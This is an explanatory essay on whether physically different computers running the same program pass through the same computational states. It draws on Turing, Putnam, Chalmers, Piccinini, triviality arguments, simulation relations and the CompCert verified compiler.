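# Can a program's computational states be identified independently of the hardware that runs it, once timing is set aside?

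## What does it mean to say that a PC and a Mac are in the same computational state?

A computational state is a state of a machine described by its place in a computation, without reference to the machine's physical make-up. Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that two physically different machines can be in the same computational state. The standard example is a PC and a Mac running the same program, which are said to go through the same states apart from differences of timing. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Functionalists have used the example as a model of how a human being and a creature with a very different body could both be in pain.

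Suppose the program reads a list of numbers, adds them up and shows the total. The programmer writes it once, in a language such as C, but neither machine can run that text directly. Each processor can execute only the instructions in its own instruction set, the basic operations built into its hardware. Most PCs have x86 processors, while current Macs have Apple's own chips, which use an instruction set from the company Arm. So a program called a compiler translates the programmer's text into one sequence of machine instructions for the PC and another for the Mac. When the two machines run, different circuits switch in different orders, and the electric charges that encode the running total sit in different places.

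If a PC and a Mac are ever in the same computational state, they are so at a level of description above the hardware. When both machines add up the list 5, 4, 3, 8, each reaches a point where it has added the first three numbers, holds 12 as its running total and has one number left. On the usual view, this is a single computational state that both machines reach. They may take different lengths of time to get there, so careful statements of the claim include the words "modulo timing", meaning that two runs count as the same computation even if their steps take different amounts of physical time.

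"State" here means a kind of state. The PC holding its 12 on Tuesday and the Mac holding its 12 on Wednesday are separate events, and the question is whether they are states of the same kind. Philosophers call the kind a type and each occurrence of it a token. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) draws the same distinction for minds. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about what all pains have in common, but most functionalists grant that each particular pain is a physical event. The question about the PC and the Mac is therefore one of individuation, which concerns what makes two states the same or different in kind.

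### Turing's exception for speed

The claim goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which discusses discrete-state machines, Turing's term for machines that jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round 120 degrees once a second, so it has three resting positions. A lever can hold the wheel still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. To describe the machine abstractly, Turing named the positions q1, q2 and q3, named the lever's two settings, and drew up a table giving the next state for each combination of present state and lever setting. A second table gives the state in which the lamp is on.

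The wheel's material does not appear in these tables. Neither does the second. A wheel that clicked round once an hour would have exactly the same ones. (The sharp division into three states is itself an idealisation. Turing granted that everything really moves continuously, and that a light switch passes through positions between on and off which for most purposes people can ignore.)

A digital computer that stores the table of another discrete-state machine can work out what that machine would do. Turing concluded that one computer, with a suitable program for each job, can do the work of all the others, "considerations of speed apart", and that all digital computers are therefore "in a sense equivalent". He applied this to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that was never completed. The Engine would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards, and Turing estimated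 that it would have been about a hundred times slower than the computer then working at Manchester. Since it was still equivalent to other digital computers in this sense, he concluded that the use of electricity, which computers and nervous systems have in common, could have no theoretical importance.

So the claim has excluded timing from the start. But speed matters later in the same paper. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Speed doesn't affect which processes a computer can carry out, but in this game the mimicking computer has to calculate quickly enough, because the interrogator could identify a machine that took a year over each reply. Turing's final version of the question therefore allows for increasing the computer's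 storage and "suitably increasing its speed of action".

The equivalence also concerns only what people can program the machines to do. Turing noted that some machines can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, while others can perform only very simple operations such as writing down a 0. A computer also need not have the same set of states as the machine it mimics. By Turing's count, the Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 possible states and the wheel had three, so their states cannot be paired one to one when the computer mimics the wheel. At best, one could sort the computer's states into large groups and pair three of the groups with q1, q2 and q3. Universality does not settle whether such a pairing is enough for "the same computational state".

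### Putnam's machine tables

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned tables like these into a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Putnam's machine-state functionalism treats any creature with a mind as a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer whose table has lines of this form:

If the machine is in state S_i and receives input I_j, it goes into state S_k and produces output O_l.

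In Putnam's preferred version, each line gives probabilities for the next state and output. On this view, mental states are states in the table. Block illustrates the idea with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In state S1 a dime brings out a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel brings out nothing and moves it to S2. In S2 a nickel brings out a Coke, a dime brings out a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. These relations are all there is to being S1 or S2, so, as Block points out, the two states can have any nature that connects them in the right way to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes.

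The table again has no column for duration, so a machine that handed over the Coke the next morning would satisfy it as well as one that took a second. The exception for timing follows from the table's format; functionalists of this kind did not add it later to meet an objection. The table does specify order, because each line links one state to the next.

Putnam reached this theory in stages, which Piccinini traces in *The Mind as Neural Software?*. In 1960 Putnam noticed only an analogy: both mental states and Turing machine states are defined by how they affect, and respond to, inputs, outputs and other states. He did not say that mental states are machine states, since the mind might not be a causally closed system. In a later paper he allowed that the mind might be something more complicated than a Turing machine. Only in another paper of 1967 did he identify mental states with the states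 of a probabilistic Turing machine. The analogy alone did not require that conclusion. Piccinini suspects that Putnam drew it largely because he believed that everything has a computational description at some level, which would mean that the theory said rather little about minds in particular.

It soon ran into another difficulty. A machine is in only one table state at a time, because a table state is the total state of the system, whereas a person can be hungry, worried and thinking about the rain all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason that simply equating mental states with table states lost its importance. The same problem arises for the PC and the Mac, because the claim that they are in the same state concerns only the part of each machine's condition that belongs to the program, and not, for example, the clock in the corner of the screen.

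### Functionalism without computation

Putnam's choice of the machine table as his main example made functionalism and the computational theory of mind look like one doctrine, and Piccinini argues that philosophers have confused them ever since. In his account, functionalism holds that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to the brain. Computationalism holds that this organisation is computational. Together they form computational functionalism, whose slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain.

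Either of the first two views can be true without the other. An engineer can explain a whole engine by its functional organisation, in which the camshaft's job is to lift the valves, without supposing that the engine runs a program. A mind might likewise have a functional organisation without running a program. The confusion arises if functional organisation is defined as whatever a machine table captures, because functionalism then entails computationalism by definition. Piccinini's example is Paul Churchland's 2005 argument that functionalism is false because the brain is not a classical computer. The argument works only if functionalism requires the brain to be one.

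The slogan about software also has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the brain stores and executes programs, much as a PC does. On the weak reading, mental states are computational states of some kind, but the brain need not store a program. The PC and the Mac fit the strong reading best, since each has a program in its memory. Someone who accepts only the weak reading can still use the example, but has to say what two brains have in common that corresponds to the shared program.

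The difference between functionalism and computationalism also matters for timing. Piccinini counts temporal relations between the activities of components as part of a mechanism's functional organisation. His example, that blood enters the arteries after it leaves the heart, concerns order, which a machine table can preserve. But his definition also allows for rates and durations, and a heart that beat once an hour would not do the job of a heart. A functionalist who is not a computationalist may therefore have no reason to set timing aside.

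### Corkscrews and computers

Two further terms describe how a state can be independent of its hardware, and multiple realizability is the weaker of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines it, in the philosophy of mind, as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. Software was the model for this thesis. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the command "copy". No single physical process occurs in all possible hardware whenever a computer copies something.

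Medium independence is a stronger condition than multiple realizability. According to the chapter *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence*, from Piccinini's 2020 book, the inputs and outputs of a medium-independent property must be multiply realizable too. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, reports Piccinini's example of removing corks from wine bottles. The task is multiply realizable, since one device grips the cork with a screw and another pumps air in beneath it. But it is not medium independent, because every such device has to work on a cork and a bottle, and any description of the task has to mention them. Addition is medium independent. It can be done with beads, gears or voltages, provided that the medium has enough distinguishable conditions and that something can change them in the right way.

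That chapter also distinguishes multiple realizability from variable realizability, where the lower-level properties differ but do not amount to different mechanisms. By this standard, the PC and the Mac are a fairly weak example of multiple realizability. Both are electronic and switch transistors, so someone who looks only at single transistors may see the same mechanism in both. Their mechanisms differ at a higher level, in how the processors are organised. A Mac and a finished Analytical Engine would be a much better test of whether the medium matters.

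Philosophers dispute the stronger notion, medium independence. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley distinguishes two ideas that go by that name and argues that neither can do what Piccinini's theory of computation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists "medium-flexible" as an alternative term. This milder term has some merit, because every actual run of a program needs a medium capable of carrying it out. The description of the process is still independent of the medium, since it mentions no particular one.

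### Same function, same states, same mind

A person who says that a PC and a Mac "do the same thing" may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Same function.** Given the same inputs, both machines produce the same outputs.
- **Same states.** On the way from input to output, both machines pass through the same computational states in the same order.
- **Same mind.** If the program produced mental states in one machine, it would produce the same mental states in the other.

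Two machines can compute the same function without going through the same states. Suppose two machines each sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time, holding 1, then 3, then 6, then 10, up to 5,050. The other multiplies 100 by 101, holds 10,100, and halves it. They reach the same answer but have almost no intermediate values in common. Piccinini observes that indefinitely many programs can produce the same behaviour, but that at any given time there is a fact about which of them a given processor is executing. Giving both machines the same program text makes their states more likely to match but doesn't guarantee it, because a compiler may change the method as long as the answer is still correct.

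To support the claim that a PC and a Mac compute the same function, we need Turing's universality result, enough memory, and some evidence that the compilers and processors work properly. The claim that they are in the same computational states requires an account of implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. Without one, we can't say which physical conditions of the PC count as holding a running total of 12. We also need to examine what the two machines do between input and output, at some stated level of detail.

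We need a premise about minds, such as computational functionalism, to conclude that two machines running the same program have the same mind. No study of computers can supply that premise. Block thinks functionalism's major weakness is that it seems clearly conceivable for something to have the causal role of pain without being a pain. Someone persuaded by this can accept everything said about the states of the PC and the Mac and still deny that a shared program would mean a shared mind. Conversely, Putnam, who had turned against his own functionalist theory by 1988, argued that creatures could share a mental state while their computational states differed.

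How much is lost by setting timing aside also depends on whether we are comparing functions or states. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, so ignoring timing omits nothing from a comparison of functions. It also omits nothing from a comparison of states if a state is defined entirely by its place in a machine table, but it may omit a good deal if the program has deadlines to meet. Turing's remark about speed concerned which computing processes a single machine can carry out, so it applies to sameness of function. Extending it to minds would require showing that a pain or a train of thought could survive a thousandfold slowdown, and a machine table cannot show that because it doesn't specify speed.

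## What must a machine do physically to be in a given computational state?

To say that a PC is holding 12 as its running total, we need a way to map the PC's physical states to the states of an abstract machine. The simplest proposal, now called the simple mapping account, is that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computational states, and the physical states follow one another in the same pattern as the computational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Putnam's papers of the 1960s.

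The philosopher David Chalmers added a requirement about causes. He states it for finite-state automata in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012), which he wrote in 1993. Finite-state automata, such as Block's vending machine, are abstract machines whose machine tables have finitely many lines. Chalmers writes each line as a rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), where S and I are the present state and input, and S′ and O′ are the next state and output.

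A physical system P implements an automaton M if some mapping f from P's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of M meets the following condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M. Whenever P is in a state s with f(s) = S and gets an input i with f(i) = I, the combination reliably causes P to go into some state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and to give some output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

The capital letters stand for the automaton's states and the small letters for physical ones. The mapping usually assigns many physical states to one automaton state, since no machine returns to exactly the same arrangement of atoms. It can also leave out some physical states, such as those a switch passes through between off and on.

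### A machine that tells odd from even

Consider an automaton that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses. It has two states, Even and Odd. At each step its input is either Pulse or None, and its output is 1 if the count is now odd and 0 if it is even. It has four rules:

- (Even, None) → (Even, 0)
- (Even, Pulse) → (Odd, 1)
- (Odd, None) → (Odd, 1)
- (Odd, Pulse) → (Even, 0)

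We can build it from a push-button that stays down when pressed once and pops up when pressed again. A rod connects the button to a small flag, which rises when the button is down.

We can also build it from transistors. The circuit stores a voltage that is either low or high. A small group of transistors called an exclusive-or gate takes the stored voltage and the voltage on an input wire, and outputs a high voltage if exactly one of them is high. At each tick of a clock signal, the circuit replaces the stored voltage with the gate's output. The stored voltage also drives a lamp.

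The two mappings are as follows.

| Automaton | Push-button | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Even | button up | stored voltage below 1 volt |
| Odd | button latched down | stored voltage above 4 volts |
| None | nobody presses during the step | input wire below 1 volt at the tick |
| Pulse | one full press and release | input wire above 4 volts at the tick |
| 0 | flag lowered | lamp dark |
| 1 | flag raised | lamp lit |

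Now we check each rule on both devices.

- **(Even, None) → (Even, 0).** If the button is up and nobody presses it, a spring keeps it up and the flag stays down. If the stored voltage and the input are both low, the gate gives a low voltage, so the stored voltage stays low and the lamp stays dark.
- **(Even, Pulse) → (Odd, 1).** If the button is up and someone presses it, a catch holds it down and the flag rises. If the stored voltage is low and the input is high, the gate gives a high voltage. The circuit stores it and the lamp lights.
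- **(Odd, None) → (Odd, 1).** If the button is down and nobody presses it, the catch keeps it there and the flag stays up. If the stored voltage is high and the input is low, the gate again gives a high voltage, so the lamp stays lit.
- **(Odd, Pulse) → (Even, 0).** If the button is down and someone presses it, the catch lets go, the button pops up and the flag drops. If both voltages are high, the gate gives a low voltage, so the circuit stores a low voltage and the lamp goes out.

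So both devices implement the automaton. After three pulses, the button is down and the stored voltage is high. Each device is then in a physical state that its own mapping assigns to Odd, and on Chalmers's account that is enough to put them in the same computational state relative to this automaton. A single machine can implement many automata at once (Chalmers's computer was running a text editor and a clock program), so two machines in the same state relative to one automaton may be in different states relative to another.

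All four rules still hold if we relabel the circuit so that a low stored voltage maps to Odd, a high one to Even, a dark lamp to 1 and a lit lamp to 0. The circuit implements the automaton either way, but we can't tell which state it is in until we settle whether a lit lamp counts as 1 or as 0. Chalmers allows for restrictions of this kind on how inputs and outputs map, but doesn't say in general what they should be.

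### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

By 1988 Putnam had come to think that almost anything could pass a test based on mappings. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. An open system is one that outside forces can affect, which includes nearly everything. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

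Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. Let s1 be the set of all the total states that a rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7, which ends at 12:07. These sets don't overlap, because no total state recurs.

We can choose an automaton, such as one that alternates forever between states A and B. We can then define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", and map a to A and b to B. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton's rules require.

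We only have to group the minutes differently to get a different automaton. Without its lever, Turing's clicking wheel becomes an inputless automaton that cycles through q1, q2 and q3. The rock implements that too, if we map s1, s4 and s7 to q1, s2 and s5 to q2, and s3 and s6 to q3. If this is right, the PC and the Mac are in the same computational state, and so are the desk and the coffee cup. And if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, then rocks have minds. Putnam did not believe that rocks have minds, so he concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for a theory of mind.

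The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) retells his argument, which compares a computer running Microsoft Word with the brick wall behind it. The wall contains more than 10^25 moving atoms, so Searle claimed that some pattern of changes in it almost certainly has the same structure as the one in the computer. He did not exhibit such a pattern, and a sceptic could reasonably ask him to. Putnam's argument is more troubling because it includes a method for constructing the mapping.

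Ordinary computers also have states like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", which makes it hard to object that such a disjunction isn't a proper physical state. Sprevak points out that many of a PC's physical states are disjunctions of electrical signals in different components at different locations. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection either, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

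### Rules for cases that never occur

Chalmers objects instead that the rock does not obey the automaton's rules. It only happens to go through the right sequence between 12:00 and 12:07. For the rule A → B to hold, it must be true that if the rock were in state a, it would go into state b, however it had reached a.

Even the transitions that do occur fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock will seem to alternate between 0 and 1. But the same rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool down. Putnam tried to show that each state of his rock determines the next by arguing that an all-knowing observer could work out the rock's future. Chalmers notes that this observer would also need to know the outside conditions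 during the following minute, which aren't part of the rock's present state.

The rules must also hold for transitions that never occur. Imagine a faulty push-button that stays down for good once someone has pressed it. If it receives a single press, it goes through exactly the same states as the working button: up, then down. It even satisfies three of the four rules. But it does not implement the odd-even automaton, because it would not pop up if someone pressed it again, and this is true even if nobody ever does. Chalmers's diagnosis is that Putnam matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one run. (Tim Maudlin has questioned whether conscious experience could depend on what would have happened, but that is a separate doubt.)

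However, this reply helps little with inputless automata. Chalmers himself proved that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless finite-state automaton, including all its unused rules. A clock is a part of the system that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens outside, and a dial is a part that has many settings and stays at whichever one it is put.

Suppose the automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. When the dial is at 1, the clock's odd-numbered states map to A and its even-numbered states to B. When the dial is at 2, they map to C and D respectively. If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B. Had it been at 2, the system would have alternated between C and D, so the rules for C and D hold as well. A larger automaton may need more dial settings, and the clock must never run out of states, since its last state would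 have no successor. Chalmers thinks most continuous systems probably contain such a clock. Sprevak says one could be added by putting a wristwatch inside the system.

So Putnam was nearly right about inputless automata. Chalmers responds that they are the wrong things to compare a mind with. Each state of an inputless automaton has only one successor, so from any starting state the machine follows a fixed sequence that ends in a cycle. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a fixed sequence, but it is not a cognitive system, because nothing that happened in front of it could change that sequence.

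This changes when the automaton has inputs. A watch can't implement the odd-even automaton if pulses have no effect on it. From any state that maps to Even, the watch goes into the same next state whether or not a pulse arrives. That next state would have to map to Odd if a pulse arrived and to Even if none did, and it can't map to both.

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam argued only that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Suppose one automaton always gives 0, while another calculates whether its input is prime and then gives 0 in either case. On Putnam's view, any device that behaves like one of them implements both. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, since a system's internal workings would matter only for what they contribute to behaviour. Chalmers replied that this mapping, too, covers only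 the inputs that actually arrive. But he also argued that this reply fails for a system that records all its inputs. A system with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that has its input-output behaviour, so one that always gives 0 would implement the prime-tester. Chalmers found this counterintuitive, and it was one of his reasons for looking for a more demanding kind of automaton.

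Most philosophers who have answered these arguments accept that an unrestricted mapping is too weak. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen of them, from Jerry Fodor in 1981 to Piccinini in 2015, who generally add a constraint on implementation. Peter Godfrey-Smith, for example, requires the physical states in each group to be physically similar. Neal Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 proposal, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the condition that knowing a system's exact physical state should reveal no more about the course of the computation than knowing its computational state does. The warming rock fails this condition because its temperature reveals whether this is the first 0 or the second. The clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason. Egan (2012) argues instead that deviant mappings don't make computational explanation trivial once we consider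 how a cognitive system uses the computation.

### Machines with parts

Even with inputs, a finite-state automaton is a poor description of a running program, because each of its states is a single label. The adding program's state has parts, since one variable holds the running total and another holds the position in the list. Chalmers therefore moved to what he calls combinatorial-state automata, or CSAs. The state of a CSA is a vector, an ordered list of components [S1, S2, ..., Sn] that each have a finite number of possible values. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the inputs and the old values of all the components. To implement a CSA, a physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the components, and the rules must hold reliably, as before. Chalmers also stipulates that each part occupies a distinct physical region.

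A machine that counts pulses up to three and then starts again at zero has four states as a finite-state automaton, and a wheel with four notches could implement it. As a CSA, it might have two components with two values each, giving the states [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. Two latching buttons could implement this CSA if each pulse pressed the first button and the second changed each time the first popped up. The wheel couldn't implement it, because it has no two parts that can vary independently. Finite CSAs can't compute anything that finite-state automata can't, but they place stricter requirements on the hardware.

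Chalmers's example of a demanding CSA has 1,000 components with ten possible values each. It has 10^1000 overall states, and its rules impose at least one constraint for each. Each constraint specifies one next state out of at least 10^1000. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). By comparison, the odd-even automaton has four rules, each of which specifies one of four combinations of next state and output, so transitions chosen at random would satisfy them all one time in 4^4, or 256.

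Searle's wall is excluded because the parts of a CSA have to vary independently, not because a CSA has so many rules. An inputless finite-state automaton with 10^1000 states would also have 10^1000 rules, but a clock and a dial with enough positions would satisfy all of them, because we can choose the mapping to suit the clock. With a CSA, once we have mapped one part of the wall to one component, that mapping has to keep working whatever values the other 999 components have. Chalmers also attributes the exclusion to this combinatorial structure in his 1996 paper.

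Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that satisfies his definition. Imagine a system in which every part records all the previous states of all the parts and all the inputs. We could map these records to computational states much as Putnam did with the minutes. If there are three parts, each record becomes at least three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10^47 times as long, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. No real machine will ever work like this, but Chalmers thinks that it shouldn't count as an implementation even in principle, and he concedes that his definition is imperfect as it stands.

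The requirement of distinct regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory may store a value wherever there is free space, so a component of the program need not have its own region. Chalmers suggests that the hardware might implement a more complicated CSA, which we could then relate mathematically to the simpler one. This matters for the PC and the Mac because few variables in a real program stay in one place.

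### Which abstract machine?

Other critics object to the CSA itself. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that CSAs don't represent algorithms clearly and that they are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in a single step. A component's rule can be any function of the whole previous state, so a CSA for summing the whole numbers up to 100 could have a rule that puts 5,050 straight into the answer. Adding the numbers one at a time would be just one of many possible descriptions, as would multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, and nothing in the formalism favours a description with realistic steps. Brown adds that, without further restrictions, CSAs could even "compute" the uncomputable, and that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those they were meant to exclude. Brown (2004), in *Implementation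 and indeterminacy*, also complains that CSAs are too loosely related to physical implementations.

Chalmers holds that we can translate any other abstract machine into a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) and then ask whether a physical system implements that CSA. Sprevak grants that the translation may preserve the machine's input-output behaviour, but doubts that it preserves the method. A Turing machine separates the data on its tape from the control states of its head, whereas the translated CSA represents both as entries in one vector. Sprevak also denies that using CSAs blocks the triviality arguments.

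These objections weaken Chalmers's choice of formalism more than the causal condition. Once someone has specified a CSA with sensible, small steps, we can still ask whether a machine follows its rules. But the steps have to be chosen on grounds that the CSA formalism doesn't supply.

In *Beyond Formal Structure*, Miłkowski (2011) proposes that Chalmers use abstract state machines instead. Computer scientists developed this formalism to model algorithms of every kind. Under its axioms, an algorithm determines a sequence of states for each valid input, each state is a structure that fixes what follows, and some finite description determines all the transitions. A further axiom excludes uncomputable functions by restricting the initial states to undeniably computable operations. Extended versions of the formalism also describe analog machines and quantum algorithms.

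The main advantage of an abstract state machine is that it can describe a process at whatever level of detail we choose. One description of the adding program might treat "add the next number to the total" as a single step. A more detailed one might divide this into fetching the number, adding it and storing the result. Two computers could then match at one level and differ at the next, and we could say exactly where the difference is.

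Even so, Miłkowski argues that the switch would not save Chalmers's account, because no abstract machine is enough. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber, with a reading head so worn that it tears the paper tape. No one could predict the tear from an abstract description, and he concludes that an account of implementation should cover the mechanism's complete causal structure. He makes a similar point about a Linux laptop that emulates an old Mac. The laptop can fail because its emulator breaks down, and a real Mac can't fail that way. An engineer would need to know about this physical difference, but if every possible breakdown counted towards a machine's computational state, hardly any two kinds of hardware could be in the same one. A defender of the claim about the PC and the Mac can reasonably say that it concerns machines that are working properly.

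Miłkowski observes that neither CSAs nor abstract state machines are meant to model time exactly. It is possible to design a formalism that does. Like Putnam's tables, Chalmers's condition fixes the order of states but not their duration. If somebody pressed the button once a day and the circuit's clock ticked a million times a second, both devices would satisfy the same four rules.

But a particular device may satisfy these conditions only at certain speeds. If the clock ticks before the gate has settled, the circuit may store the wrong voltage. If the input wire stays high for two ticks, the circuit counts two pulses. So timing can affect whether the physical transitions are reliable and what counts as an input, even though the automaton's states are defined without reference to timing.

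## Do real computers running the same program pass through the same states?

The adding program is short enough to follow instruction by instruction. In C, its loop looks like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total = total + a[i];
```

Here a is the list, n is its length, i is the number of items already added and total is the running total. Both i and total start at 0. A simple compiler might translate the loop as follows, where names such as rax and x8 refer to registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold the numbers it is working on.

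| Job | PC (x86-64) | Mac (Arm) |
|---|---|---|
| compare i with n | `cmp rcx, rsi` | `cmp x9, x1` |
| leave the loop if i has reached n | `jge done` | `b.ge done` |
| load the next number | (part of the next instruction) | `ldr x10, [x0, x9, lsl #3]` |
| add it to total | `add rax, [rdi + rcx*8]` | `add x8, x8, x10` |
| add 1 to i | `add rcx, 1` | `add x9, x9, #1` |
| go back to the top | `jmp loop` | `b loop` |

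Each pass through the loop takes five instructions on the PC and six on the Mac, because an x86 processor can fetch a number from memory and add it in one instruction, whereas an Arm processor has to load the number into a register first. The running total is in rax on the PC and in x8 on the Mac. The addresses differ too. Suppose the operating system puts the list at address 20,480 on the PC and 65,536 on the Mac. Each number takes up eight bytes, so after three passes the next number is at 20,504 on the PC and 65,560 on the Mac.

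But if the list is 5, 4, 3, 8, the machines have the same values for i and total every time they return to the top of the loop.

| Passes completed (i) | total on both machines | Loop instructions executed by the PC | Loop instructions executed by the Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

At one point in the third pass, the Mac has 3 in x10 and still has 9 in x8. The PC is never in a matching state between instructions.

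### Pairing the states

Computer scientists make this kind of match precise with a simulation relation, which pairs the states of one machine with the states of another. A state here consists of the contents of the registers and memory, plus the machine's place in its instructions. (We need a mapping of the kind Chalmers describes to get this far, since something has to settle which voltages count as which bits.) A relation R is a simulation of the PC by the Mac if it meets three conditions:

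- R pairs the PC's starting state with the Mac's starting state.
- Whenever R pairs a PC state p with a Mac state m, and the PC goes from p to p′ in one step, the Mac can go from m, in zero or more steps, to some state m′ that R pairs with p′.
- Paired states agree on whatever we have chosen to compare. In this case, that is the values of i and total.

For the adding program, R can pair states in which the two machines are about to do the same job with the same values. Where the PC executes one add instruction, the Mac executes two instructions, a load and an add.

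The PC can also match the Mac's steps. When the Mac loads the 3, the PC stays just before its add instruction, and R pairs that one PC state with two successive Mac states, before and after the load. Then both machines add.

Computer scientists call this standing still "stuttering". If each step on one machine had to match exactly one step on the other, the pairing would fail in the first pass, because after three instructions the PC's total is 5 and the Mac's is still 0.

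Stuttering must have a limit, however. Otherwise, a faulty Mac that kept loading the 3 forever would count as matched by a PC that stood still, although a real PC would finish and give the answer. Proofs usually prevent this by assigning each state a whole number that has to fall with every unmatched step. Since the number can't fall below zero, the unmatched steps must end.

The third condition is also necessary. Without it, we could pair every state of the PC with every state of the Mac and still meet the other conditions, because either machine could match any step by doing nothing. The PC would then count as being in the same states as a Mac playing chess. So before we ask whether two machines go through the same states, we have to say what paired states must agree about, and this choice sets the level of description.

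A compiler can break the match at the level of i and total without making a mistake. Many PC processors have instructions that add four 64-bit numbers at once, while the corresponding Mac instructions add two. With these, the Mac might keep one subtotal for the first and third numbers in our list and another for the second and fourth. Its subtotals would go from 5 and 4 to 8 and 12, and a final addition would give 20. The Mac is never in the state of having added exactly three numbers, because its subtotal of 12 is 4 + 8 rather than 5 + 4 + 3. The answer is still right because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, notes that optimisation can fuse separate statements and leave a variable without a definite location. This is one reason programmers commonly turn it off before using a debugger.

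### What a verified compiler guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked mathematical proof of its correctness. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the proof establishes that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. The proof relies on simulation relations between successive stages of the translation.

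CompCert can produce code for both x86-64 and 64-bit Arm processors. If we use it to compile the adding program, the theorem implies that both machines will show 20, but not that both will hold 12 along the way, because the running total isn't part of the observable behaviour. A correct compiler may even remove internal steps. In one of Monniaux's examples, the widely used compiler gcc reduced a short program to nothing because it had no outward effect. This should worry anyone who thinks that running a program could be enough for an experience, because a correct compiler could leave out steps that mattered to the experience if they made no difference to the output.

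The proof also depends on parts that nobody has verified. Monniaux and Boulmé's list includes the code that preprocesses the C text, the code that expands certain shorthand instructions, and the separate assembler and linker that produce the final file. The proof also assumes that its mathematical model of the processor is accurate. Some of the unverified parts have contained bugs. A mistake in the routine for copying blocks of memory silently produced wrong code on four kinds of processor, and a modified version of CompCert once printed the instruction "nand" as "and".

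Even so, CompCert is far more reliable than most compilers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites tests with randomly generated programs in which CompCert had orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The paper describes its use for software in nuclear safety systems. The developers of those systems strictly avoid the extensions that the proof doesn't cover.

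CompCert's memory model already leaves out some of the differences between our two machines. It treats a pointer, a reference to a place in memory, as a block and a distance into that block, so the addresses 20,504 on the PC and 65,560 on the Mac are both "24 bytes into the list".

Whether timing affects a program's results depends on the processor. On the processors that the modified version supports, an instruction that needs a value that isn't ready waits for it, so Monniaux and Boulmé treat wrong assumptions about delays as a performance problem, not a correctness problem. On some other processors, the instruction doesn't wait and gets the old value, so the delays are part of the code's meaning.

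### The level that functionalists need

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the method it uses, and its physical make-up. In the paper's example, a Mac and a Lenovo that both run bubble sort use the same type of method. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are the wrong way round.

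Campero and colleagues note that people use "computational functionalism" for claims at either of the first two levels, and they place Chalmers and Piccinini at the second. They also acknowledge that philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about when two physical processes count as the same method.

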